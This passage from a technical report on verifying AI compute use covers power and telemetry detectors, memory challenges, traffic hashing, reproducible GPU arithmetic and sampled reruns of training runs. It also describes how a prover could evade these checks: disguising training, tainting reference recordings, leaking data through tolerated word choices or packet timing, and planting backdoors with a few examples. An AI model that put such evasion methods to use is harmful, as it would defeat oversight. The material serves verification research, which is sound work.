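A verifier may not need to count hidden operations if it can recognise the kind of work a chip is doing. Unlike inference, training updates the weights at the end of each step. This update is limited mainly by memory speed, and the chip's current drops while it happens.

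Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier trained on these traces distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which cut training speed by between 28% and 69%. After they added examples of disguised training to the classifier's training data, it detected at least 99% of traces for three disguises it had not been trained on. For the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%, and an additional test for the weight update raised that to at least 98%.

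*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) obtained similar accuracy from nine counters built into the chips, which record figures such as temperature and memory use once a second. Collecting these readings adds almost no overhead, but they pass through software that the prover controls. This raises the separate question of whether a chip can produce readings that its owner can't falsify.

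Classifiers of this kind are built to detect training, so their makers have to supply examples of training and of attempts to disguise it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the opposite approach, in which the verifier records the current during permitted work and later raises an alarm whenever the chip does anything that looks different. This comes closer to verifying the claim that the chip did "this and nothing more", because the prover has to declare every kind of work and anything else counts as suspicious.

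The experiment used one H200 and a small language model with 168 million weights. Kimpson recorded the current for 23.4 hours during idle time, inference, training, non-AI work and five kinds of disguised training. The detector learned only from idle time and the two phases of inference, reading a prompt and generating an answer. A separate recording of idle time and answer generation was used to set its alarm threshold. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. On a separate test day, training alternated with declared inference in 188 complete episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The detector caught all 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

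The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, more than eight of which were idle. The test included less than half an hour of answer generation, which is too little to establish a reliable false-alarm rate for a busy server. At one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, inspectors watching 16,384 chips would receive about 1,900 an hour. An alarm also indicates only that the work was undeclared. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, so someone would have to find out whether the cause was a forbidden run, a software update or a mistake in the declaration.

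The weak point is the reference recording, which the verifier has to make on the prover's machines. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time on the test day. A verifier would notice that such a detector was useless, but might not notice if the reference contained some training. When training made up about 5% of the recording used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every window of the best-disguised run and raised no extra alarms on declared work. Verifiers can guard against this by witnessing the recording and later running known training as a test. Passing this test is not conclusive, because the same detector still caught more than 99% of ordinary, undisguised training. The recording also has to span several days, because a detector whose reference was made in one short session wrongly flagged 29% of answer generation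 from other days.

A single power meter for the whole building would be simpler to install than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, exchange results and repeat the cycle about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, devised a detector that tracks this cycle even as it speeds up or slows down. It needs only two readings a second and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of such observations. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same quality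 by 93% to 267%.

All of the power traces in that study were simulated, so the measured evidence for power sensing covers individual chips but not whole buildings. The detector also responds to any load with a similar rhythm, and it depends on the chips working in step, which a developer might one day avoid. Nobody has yet shown that either method works on a cluster like the one in the 100-day example.

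### Timed questions about memory

Training the Llama model takes 4.86 terabytes of memory for the weights and optimizer state alone, so chips whose memory is full of other data cannot train it. A verifier can use this by sending the prover a short random seed, from which the chips must generate enough data to fill their memory. The verifier then asks for randomly chosen pieces of the data. If generating a piece takes noticeably longer than looking it up, a quick reply shows that the chip had the piece in memory. The verifier can check the reply by generating the same piece itself.

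If the data fills almost all the memory, the challenge also wipes it by overwriting whatever was there. The prover then reloads the approved model. Very little memory can be left unfilled. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calculates that a hidden one-gigabyte model would take up only 0.005% of the 19,200 gigabytes in a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each. All the memory also has to be full at the same moment, since the prover could otherwise move data from one device to another. *Memory Wipes*, by Amodo, the company that hosted Kimpson's H200, explains that some of the memory in Nvidia's GB200 system cannot be wiped, partly because it holds drivers and keys.

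The timing is only as reliable as the verifier's knowledge of the hardware. *notes on software based compute usage verification* first models a single chip, then allows for a prover that stores data on a disk or has another processor do some of the work. The deadline has to be too short for the prover to do either, but long enough that an honest prover's chip always meets it.

A related method keeps the chips busy with work that the verifier has chosen. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) designed four probes for chips whose hardware and software may both be untrustworthy. The probes are a puzzle that many parts of the chip can work on at once, a chain of calculations that has to run in order, a set of large matrix multiplications, and a test of whether data is in the chip's own fast memory. The answers tend to arrive late if the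 chip is busy with something else. Monfared and colleagues found that these delays could reveal patterns of use, but they offer the probes as indicators, not proofs, of what a chip was doing.

Puzzles could in principle fill the 32 unexplained days with work that the verifier can check. But running 16,384 H100s at full power for that long would take about 8.8 gigawatt-hours of electricity, so switching them off would make more sense. Puzzles and memory challenges are more useful when chips have to stay on, for instance to serve customers whose demand varies. The verifier can estimate how much computing or memory the logged requests needed and compare this with what the chips have. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that, to slow training substantially, this comparison would have to account for more than 95% of the compute, because a determined state might have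 the other 5% in secret sites anyway. If that weren't possible, its author would want memory wipes every few minutes. The author at first knew of no prototype that met either standard, but later added that memory challenges were probably workable and that prototypes might follow within months.

### Recording everything that goes in and out

Hidden work is of little use to the prover if its results never leave the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* therefore proposes hashing the cluster's traffic. Network taps on every data link between the cluster and the outside world would compute the hashes and send them to the verifier, while the prover keeps the traffic itself. The verifier could later pick some of the hashes and ask for the data behind them. An auditing environment would open the data and report only the verdict to the verifier.

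The design guards against misuse by either side, and neither side has to trust a chip made by the other. The prover might hide messages in the parts of a data packet that normally carry arbitrary numbers, or in the timing of the packets. The device therefore overwrites those numbers with random ones that both sides helped to generate, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. The verifier might smuggle out the prover's secrets along with the hashes, so a passive optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives.

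If the prover has declared 32 days of idle time, almost any substantial traffic during that period would contradict the declaration. An absence of traffic would be much weaker evidence that the chips were idle, because a training run can go on for weeks without sending anything outside the cluster. Taps at the edge of the cluster record nothing until somebody tries to use the result elsewhere. A very short message, such as whether an experiment succeeded, could also be valuable and would be much harder to stop than a copy of a model. The designers suggest also tapping the links between chips to record the data exchanged during the work. They assume that inspectors can rule out any other way for information to leave, such as a hidden radio transmitter.

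The proposal has not yet been tested in hardware. The designers' software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at that higher speed. The designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The largest leak the designers identify is in the answers an AI model sends to customers. If the verifier reruns a request and gets a slightly different answer, it has to decide whether rounding caused the difference. Any difference it tolerates gives the prover some freedom to choose the wording, which the prover can use to leak information. The designers estimate that existing methods of checking allow a leak of about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens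 a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The leak shrinks towards zero as reruns come closer to reproducing every answer exactly.

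## Whether two parties' machines can reach identical results

Honest parties can get different bits from the same program because the order of additions affects the rounding. That order depends on how each chip divides up the work.

Suppose three correctly working chips each keep three significant digits and have to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −100. The exact answer is 0.8. The first chip adds from left to right and gets 0, because 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100 both times. The second gives each half of the list to a different worker, gets 100 and −99.6, and adds those to get 0.4. The third pairs the first number with the last, and the middle two with each other, and gets 0.8.

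If two parties used the first two chips, they would agree on the inputs to this sum and disagree on the output. A referee who added from left to right would rule against the party that got 0.4, even though that party had run the program honestly. A referee with the third chip would get a result that matched neither party's.

Real chips keep more digits, but a matrix multiplication in a large model adds up thousands of products, so rounding differences still arise. In training, a difference in the last digit of one weight carries over into every later step. In inference, a small difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and the texts then diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the word it rated most likely, and produced 80 different answers.

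### Random differences and repeatable ones

One common explanation for differing results is that a GPU's many workers finish in an unpredictable order. This does happen with atomic additions, in which several workers add their results to the same place in memory as soon as they are ready. The order can change from run to run and isn't recorded, so a verifier can't repeat it.

But atomic additions are rare in inference. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran models repeatedly on several kinds of Nvidia GPU with unmodified software. The results were identical to the last bit except with certain routines for unpacking compressed weights, which used atomic additions. Switching routines for the same compressed model removed the randomness.

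A verifier could know the cause of most other differences. The most common cause is batch size, the number of requests a server handles together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which concluded that answers vary mainly because server load changes. The customer can't see the load, so the variation looks random. Cankaya found that the number of other requests in the batch affected the results, but their content did not.

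Software versions can also change the results. Moving from version 11.8 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100 chip. Chips of the same type produced identical bits, even when they came from different cloud companies. The H100 and H200, which have the same arithmetic hardware, also matched each other, but the A100 and H100 did not.

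A deterministic program gives the same bits every time on one machine, but it may give different bits on another. If the parties to a dispute have matching machines, the program only has to be deterministic. If their machines differ, it must also be bitwise reproducible, giving the same bits on both, which is much more demanding.

### Making every machine use the same order

Arun and colleagues built the RepOps library for Verde. Each number in the product of two matrices is a separate sum. RepOps computes many of these sums at once, but adds the terms within each sum one by one in a fixed order.

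Arun and colleagues say in their introduction that large matrix multiplications take under 30% longer, but their detailed results range from about 35% longer on one GPU to 60–70% on another. On an A100, inference with a billion-weight Llama model took 58% longer and training took 67% longer. On the smaller T4, training took almost five times as long.

These figures compare RepOps with ordinary programs that also use 32-bit arithmetic. Large training runs mostly use 16-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's GPUs perform on special matrix units called tensor cores. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), tensor cores are at least ten times as fast as the rest of the chip for some calculations. But Nvidia does not document exactly how tensor cores round, and their rounding changes between chip generations.

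*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic reproducible training run. The team, at Gensyn, used a newer version of RepOps to train a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, which took 48 H100s about 28 days. On one server with eight GPUs, the 16-bit version of RepOps ran at a twelfth of the speed of PyTorch, the standard software for this work.

For the full run, the team therefore did most of the matrix multiplications with 8-bit whole numbers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result, and the program can use the tensor cores. This reduced the slowdown to about a factor of five on all 48 GPUs, or nearly seven when the program also hashed the model's state after every step. The 8-bit arithmetic also made the model's prediction error drift away from that of a 16-bit run on the same data.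 The gap reached about 0.2 by the end, when the error was about 2.6.

If the fivefold slowdown also applied to training a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3, 67 days of training would become about 11 months. Donaghy and colleagues expect to speed up the hashing and see room for other improvements. But a developer racing its competitors would be unlikely to accept anything close to this delay for an audit.

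A more modest approach uses batch-invariant kernels, which give each request the same result whatever the batch size, but only on chips of the same model. (A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU.) Thinking Machines Lab released a set in 2025, and estimates of how much they slow computation vary. Cankaya gives a loss of about 20% of throughput, while *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives a 20% slowdown in matrix multiplication alone. A forum summary of the company's post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, mentions a whole task that went from 26 seconds to 42.

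The overhead has probably fallen since then. According to Cankaya, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its own batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models and reports minimal overhead. But Cankaya also points out a drawback of batch invariance for compute accounting. If batch size doesn't affect the answers, a verifier can't use them to check how many requests a server was handling.

Cooper and colleagues extended this approach to several generations of Nvidia chips. Their kernels avoid the tensor cores and use only instructions whose rounding follows an international standard. In seven test multiplications, the A100, L40S and H100 all gave identical bits. With Nvidia's own library, none of the seven gave the same result on all three chips, and where two chips disagreed, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed. The new kernels ran up to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier method for making answers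 more consistent, but that method also does all its arithmetic in 32 bits, so the comparison doesn't show how much speed a company would lose relative to its normal 16-bit service. The kernels also cover only the part of the model that does most of the arithmetic.

### Imitating the original chip

Cankaya proposes leaving the prover's software as it is and recording what a verifier would need to repeat the rounding. The record includes the chip model, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one whole number each time data passes through the model.

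A verifier with the same kind of chip can then repeat the calculation directly. For verifiers without one, Cankaya wrote an emulator that imitates the GPU's arithmetic on ordinary processors. For example, an A100's tensor core adds eight products to a running total at once. It lines up the numbers by size and cuts off any digits beyond a fixed width, and the emulator does the same. GPUs also use built-in tables to approximate functions such as exponentials. For one such function, Cankaya gave the chip every possible 32-bit input and stored the outputs in a four-gigabyte table.

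The tests used a language model with 4 billion weights. Each of its layers has an attention block and a feed-forward block. In the feed-forward block, the emulator reproduced every tested value from the L40, L40S, A100 and H100 when the chips used an open library of kernels. In the attention block, it matched all 71 million values from an A100. It also matched a complete pass through the model's 36 layers on the A100, for inputs of up to 250 tokens.

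Nvidia's own library, which most developers use, was harder to emulate. On the H100 it sometimes uses unpublished kernels for short inputs, and in one multiplication with a 100-token input, 38% of the emulator's values were wrong. The emulator also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts and which include most leading models. Cankaya examined the code of one such model and found no arithmetic that the emulator lacked, but has not extended the emulator to these models. The emulator also doesn't cover training or chips from other makers.

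Cankaya expects emulation to need at least ten times as much processor time as the number of operations alone would suggest, which rules out repeating a large training run this way. But a referee in a dispute game has only one small calculation to do. In the Llama example, it was a sum of 16,384 products, which an emulator on an ordinary computer could settle by adding them in the H100's order. The verifier would still need an H100, because the search for the disputed step only works if two honest records agree up to that point.

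### Accepting near matches

Some checks may not need exact agreement. DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, checks whether a company's answers are close enough to those of a trusted copy of the model. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the two sides first agree on a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. The verifier runs the company's text through its own copy and measures how far each word falls short of the one that copy would have chosen. It then compares the average shortfall with the range found when the model is run honestly.

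With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens match exactly in honest reruns, so cheating has to show up in the tokens that don't. Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on models whose weights had been reduced to 4 bits each, which a company might do to save money. Within 300 tokens, DiFR distinguished these from the originals with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A variant that compares a compressed record of the model's internal values needed only two tokens. Milder changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the text in 8-bit form, took more tokens to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 in that case when using the words alone.

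DiFR becomes less sensitive as the verifier accepts a wider variety of machines. When the honest range for one model included both A100s and H200s, the standard version could not reliably detect the two smallest changes, one of which was a slight increase in the randomness of word choice. Using matching machines solved this, as did giving more weight to rare large deviations. Karvonen and colleagues left one legitimate program for running the model out of their main comparison because it differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit memory did. States using such a test would also have to negotiate what counts as honest, and each would want its own machines included.

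Cankaya measured which changes rounding differences can hide when an A100's work is repeated on an H100 without emulation. Switching to a different way of compressing the weights produced a difference more than 20 times the normal one between the chips. Changes in the batch size, or in the number of chips sharing the model, could not be distinguished from the normal difference. A verifier accounting for compute would want to know both, because they affect how much work a server was doing.

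A tolerance for rounding differences lets a prover leak information through its choice of words. It could also help a covert adversary, a party that cheats only if it expects not to be caught. Such a party could run altered software that leaves capacity for undeclared work, as long as the effect looks like rounding. Statistical tests can limit the adversary's gain but can't eliminate it. They also give the verifier weaker evidence, since a prover whose result falls just outside the range can blame bad luck, which it couldn't do if the two sides could reproduce every bit.

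Tolerances are even riskier in training. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. They argue that probabilistic checks could miss a few undeclared examples, whereas an exact rerun without them would not match the original.

### Determinism in training

Training is harder to repeat than inference because it also has a backward pass, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for attention layers, uses atomic additions in parts of this pass. Developers can switch to deterministic alternatives. Cankaya reports that these are already preferred for training leading models because they make training more stable and easier to repeat.

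*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) measures how much exact repeatability slows training, since its design for cryptographic proofs also requires it. The test used a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Making the run deterministic added 1.6% to the time per step with text sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Most of the added time came from the backward pass through the attention layers. The same percentages would add between one and five and a half days to a 67-day run.

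This adds far less overhead than the factor of five for *OPEN-1B* because it fixes the order on only one kind of machine. To repeat the run, a verifier would need the same chips and software and would have to divide the work in the same way.

The measurements also don't cover tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share the matrix multiplications within each layer and add up their partial results. Developers of the largest models commonly use it inside each server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that Nvidia's communication software did not add these results in a repeatable order for transfers above 128 megabytes. The settings that made the order repeatable reduced the bandwidth between the chips by 64% or 89%.

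The effect on the whole run might be much smaller, because GPUs can calculate while they exchange data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention that the better setting might lengthen each step by 6% to 10%. They propose a custom program that would remove most of this delay, but nobody has yet built it or measured the effect on a full run. The 1.6% to 8.2% range may therefore be too low for the largest models.

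*OPEN-1B* shows that a verifier can repeat a step with fewer GPUs than the prover used. Its software fixes the order of the training data and the order in which the GPUs combine their results, so one GPU can do the work of all 48 in turn. At the original speed per GPU, a single H100 would take about 22 minutes to repeat a typical step. Engineering problems interrupted the training run several times, and after each restart Donaghy and colleagues tested repeatability by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones.

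Silent hardware errors can make even matched machines disagree. Meta traced six during its Llama run, but such errors may be far more common. Citing two studies from 2021, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate one error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, at least 35 times Meta's rate. On 16,384 GPUs, that would mean an error every 40 minutes to six hours. If each error changed the weights, every 16-hour interval in the Llama example would probably contain at least one mismatch, and the parties would need much more frequent checkpoints.

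### When the two sides use different makers' chips

Rival states may not have the same chips at all. One might train on Nvidia's and the other on Huawei's.

Different makers' chips can produce identical results. Anyone can replay a step of *OPEN-1B* on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips or either of the two main families of CPU and get the same bits. Donaghy and colleagues had to remove several differences besides the order of addition. Some chips multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while others round after each part, so RepOps makes them all round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other machines do the same. It also replaces each maker's random-number generator with a common one.

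Huawei's chips are not on the list of supported hardware, and there appears to be no published case of a Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip reproducing each other's training bit for bit. The same method might work for both, but somebody would first have to find out how Huawei's chips round numbers and write new kernels for them. Both states would also want to inspect the common library, but Gensyn describes RepOps as proprietary. Above all, both would have to train at the library's speed, unless they used it only for their few most important runs.

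Emulation would let each side train at full speed on its own chips. Researchers have worked out how some of AMD's matrix units round their results, and Cankaya expects the emulator's approach to carry over to them. But according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, each maker's chip currently needs its own hand-written description. A verifier with Huawei chips could use an emulator to check selected calculations from the prover's records of an Nvidia run, or the last calculation in a dispute, but not to repeat the whole run.

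Both sides would have to accept the emulator as a faithful copy of the chip. A state that wrote the description of its own chips could include errors and later use them to excuse a false result. If the other state could obtain the chip, it could guard against this by running the chip and the emulator on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list as an open question how many such tests would be enough.

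## Who would do the rerunning, and how much of it

A dispute game needs a second party that owns matching machines and uses them honestly. In Verde, a dispute begins when two parties report different results for the same program, so the challenger must already have done the whole run. Arun and colleagues note that this at least doubles the total compute. Their reproducible software adds more, but they still put the total at less than ten times the compute of the run alone.

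Even then, the referee accepts a false result if every party is dishonest and they agree on it in advance, because no dispute arises and the referee never looks at the run. Adding a third party helps only if that party is honest, and it requires another full run.

### Who could repeat a leading developer's run

To repeat Meta's largest Llama 3 run in the same time, a verifier would need 16,384 H100s, which would cost about $490 million at the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues cite. A state with 1,024 H100s would need about three years. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and leading developers have since used much more compute. In practice, only another leading developer, or a state that hosts one, could repeat such a run from start to finish, and it would have to take the machines from its own models.

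Baker and colleagues propose running the checks on "trusted clusters", where the verifier supplies and operates the chips and the prover controls what information leaves the building. The clusters they propose are small, so they could repeat parts of a large run but not all of it.

Smaller states could also divide the work. Donaghy and colleagues designed *OPEN-1B* for a shared audit of this kind. They published the training data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, a hash for every step, and a program that replays any step on an ordinary computer. The run had roughly 85,000 steps. At 22 minutes per step, one H100 would take about three and a half years to check them all, but a thousand auditors with one H100 each would take about 31 hours. Since a lazy or dishonest auditor could approve a step without replaying it, several auditors should check each step.

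A step of the Llama run is much bigger. The weights and optimizer state alone would fill the memory of about 60 H100s, and a cluster of 1,024 H100s would need about a minute and a half per step. Eleven countries with clusters of that size could together repeat the run in a little over three months. But *OPEN-1B* keeps nothing secret from its auditors, and few developers would give their data and weights to eleven governments.

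A state without chips would have to rely on others to do the reruns. Baker and colleagues suggest that, under an agreement between the United States and China, a third country might trust each power to gather intelligence on the other, because both have an interest in doing so. The same reasoning applies to reruns, unless both powers prefer to overlook violations.

### Checking a random sample

A verifier can check a training run by repeating only part of it. The prover divides the run into segments, saves a checkpoint at each boundary, and commits to all the checkpoints with a single hash. The verifier then picks some segments at random and reruns each from the checkpoint at its start to see whether it produces the one at its end. The verifier must pick the segments after the prover commits, using a source of randomness that neither side can predict or control, such as a public random-number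 service.

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false. A random draw then has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a genuine segment, and k draws in a row all land on genuine ones with a chance of (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random draws have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of including at least one false segment. If 10% are false, 29 draws are enough for the same chance, and if 0.1% are false, it takes about 3,000. The same 300 draws work whether the run has ten thousand segments or ten million.

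If the result of a drawn segment doesn't match, the parties can use a dispute game to settle who is right. The dispute covers a segment of perhaps a hundred steps that both have just rerun, so the verifier never has to repeat the whole run.

Sampling works much less well when only a few segments are false. If the Llama run had 10,000 segments of 100 steps each, 300 draws would cover 3% of it and have a 3% chance of catching a single false segment. With five false segments, the chance of catching at least one would be 14%. For a 95% chance of catching a single false segment, the verifier would have to repeat 95% of the run. But a dispute between two complete runs will expose even one false step.

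Shorter segments reduce the verifier's work but increase the prover's storage:

| Steps per segment | Storage for checkpoints | Share of the run in 300 draws | Time on 1,024 H100s | Chance of catching a single false segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9 PB | 30% | 322 days | 30% |
| 100 | 49 PB | 3% | 32 days | 3% |
| 10 | 486 PB | 0.3% | 3 days | 0.3% |

Segments of 100 steps would take up a fifth of Meta's 240 petabytes of storage, and segments of ten steps would not fit. Sampling therefore suits checking rules about the bulk of a run, such as what most of the training data contained, but it is a poor way to find a few examples that plant a backdoor.

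A verifier who knows what kind of cheating to look for can sometimes do better. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides the work by layer as well as by step. To look for poisoned training data, the customer can check only the block of layers that receives the input, at every step of the run. This takes a fraction of the work of rerunning everything, but it leaves the other layers unchecked.

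### Deterring a prover who fears detection

A 95% chance of detection may be enough if the prover has a lot to lose. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but not to get caught. A protocol for such parties guarantees that honest participants will detect cheating with at least a stated probability, rather than making cheating impossible. Aumann and Lindell showed that this weaker goal allows much more efficient protocols.

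*SoK* (2019), a survey of game theory in cryptocurrency security, compares this to adding a punishment to the cheater's payoff. If G is the gain from cheating undetected, L the loss from getting caught and p the chance of detection, cheating doesn't pay when

p × L > (1 − p) × G

At a 95% chance of detection, the loss only has to exceed a nineteenth of the gain. At 14%, it has to be about six times the gain, and at 3%, more than 32 times.

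Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, apply a fuller version to companies that fine-tune models for customers. Honest companies sometimes fail the check by accident, so they prefer honest work only when

(p − e) × (R + L) > S + (1 − p) × V

Here, e is the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work, R is the payment for the job, L is the deposit a company forfeits, S is the computing cost cheating saves, and V is any other benefit from cheating. For a modelled job of a million training steps, the company would have to deposit about $2,436 if checkers replayed 1% of the run, $493 if they replayed 5%, and $181 if they replayed 15%.

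States are harder to deter in this way. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from a forbidden model might put G so high that no realistic penalty could outweigh it. The verdict might also come after the model was in use. *SoK* raises a related objection to one deterrence model of this type, that defenders don't always know an attacker's motives. As a partial answer, Baker and colleagues suggest storing the programs securely until better tests exist, since a prover can't be sure of passing a check that nobody has invented yet.

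### What experiments have found

The sampling formula holds up fairly well in practice. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, trained 2,700 small models of 100,000 to 500,000 weights, some honestly and some not. A verifier reran ten segments of 50 steps from each. When 10% of a run was fabricated, the formula predicted that at most 35% would pass, and 31% to 49% did, depending on the type of model. When 30% was fabricated, the prediction was 3% and 2% to 4% passed, and when half was fabricated, none did.

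The 49% came from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45 partly fabricated runs passed. In 21 of those 22, the verifier's ten draws missed every fabricated segment. In the other, the verifier drew a fabricated segment, but the trainer had computed the first 35 of that segment's 50 steps, and the error was within the tolerance for rounding differences.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect fabrication without rerunning anything, using statistics that the trainer reported at each step. Their detectors did little better than chance, because the fabricated figures were real ones with some noise added. The reruns took less than 1.5 seconds per model, but the whole procedure still used 1.5 to 2.3 times as many resources as retraining, mainly because the verifier also trained a complete model of its own for comparison. If segments are drawn for rerunning while training is still going on,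 the draws must not reveal how many more will follow, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection.

Extra reruns can't make up for a tolerance that accepts false results. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) tested a system that reruns AI-written text and measures how similar the two versions are. One false version reversed the order and dates of two American Civil War battles. Its measured distance from the correct version was only 0.115, because the measure compares what texts are about, not whether they are true. More reruns would give a more precise estimate of that distance but would not increase it.

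To find a better measure for training, Su and colleagues compared gradients, the figures that show how much each weight contributed to the error, in *OVIG*. They replayed honest training of four language and image models on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, to see how much the gradients normally differ, and set the limit at three times those differences. Then they altered 200 out of 1,000 segments in each test, for example by leaving out some of the data or computing at lower precision. The check caught all the altered segments and rejected no honest ones. In another test, a cheating provider that knew the limit tried to change particular outputs while staying within it. It succeeded for 86% to 100% of its targets without the check and for none with it.

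These results apply only to segments that the verifier reruns. Su and colleagues recommend a setting in which five checkers replay 25 of a run's 500 segments, which adds 14.3% to the total computing. If five segments were false, the draw would miss all of them about 77% of the time. The 14.3% estimate is for a light training job that adjusts only 25 million of a model's 4 billion weights.

The prover's own records may be a better guide to which steps to rerun than purely random draws. In *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the verifier takes most of its draws from steps where the reported error or the size of the weight update looks unusual, and the rest from the whole run. With purely random draws, ten checks in a run of 200 steps would find a single false step 5% of the time. If ten steps were false, the checks would find at least one of them 41% of the time.

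The guided method worked well when the prover had used four times the declared learning rate, which scales the size of each update. If five steps were false, the verifier needed 12 draws instead of 37, and the audit took 49% less time. If ten were false, it needed 6 draws instead of 20, and the audit took 67% less time. But when the prover had skipped five updates, none of them looked unusual. The verifier then needed 46 draws instead of 37, and the audit took 38% longer. Xia and colleagues calculated these draw counts from the positions of the false steps, which a real verifier wouldn't know. A prover could also smooth its records to look normal.

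They also ran a complete audit of a 100-step fine-tuning job on a model with 7 billion weights, in which they had planted three false records. The verifier accepted the first seven steps it sampled and rejected the eighth, which had one of the false records. It replayed 34 steps to check those eight, because each check had to start from an earlier checkpoint. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Sampling saves far more on a long run, where a few hundred segments are a small part of the total.

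### Invented records

The idea of checking a training run by repeating parts of it goes back to proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The trainer keeps checkpoints and a list of the data used between them. The verifier reruns some of the intervals, prioritizing those where the weights changed most, and accepts small differences. Nguyen and colleagues report that later researchers constructed logs that passed this check for less than the cost of honest training. Su and colleagues found a similar weakness when, as in proof-of-learning, the only limit on a cheating provider was how far the final weights could differ. On an image classifier, the provider changed 60% of the outputs it targeted even when the verifier compared the weights after every step, and all of them when the verifier compared the weights every ten steps. On a language model, the provider changed none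 of its targeted outputs when the weights were compared after every step, but all of them when they were compared every 2,000 steps.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit adapted the approach to rules on large training runs. The chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they held, and the developer would keep a transcript of the training. Inspectors could then check that the transcript accounted for the fingerprints and rerun parts of it. This ties the record to particular machines, so a developer can't simply write a plausible history afterwards. But the inspectors have to trust the part of the chip that saves the fingerprints.

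If both sides can reproduce every bit, the prover can no longer use a tolerance to hide discrepancies. But a prover who made the model some other way could still contrive a record in which every segment recomputes correctly. Rerunning the whole record would not expose this either, because the contrived data would produce the same result again.

Baker and colleagues therefore combine partial reruns with further checks on the record, and list more than a dozen candidates. A public rule could fix the order of the data as well as the starting weights, which would give the prover less freedom to choose them. The verifier could test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it was just trained on, as real models tend to, or whether the model improved at a plausible rate. They say it is unclear which of these checks would be enough, and list this among the main problems for further research.

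Experimental tests of such checks have been limited. Some checks also fit poorly with current training methods. Reinforcement learning, for example, generates much of its data during training, so nobody can shuffle that data beforehand.

Another check assumes that the prover had little spare compute for inventing a record. To establish that, the verifier needs to account for the prover's machines, which relies partly on reruns of the declared work. An undetected false record could therefore make the accounts look complete, which would make the record look more credible.

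### Would the verifier check honestly?

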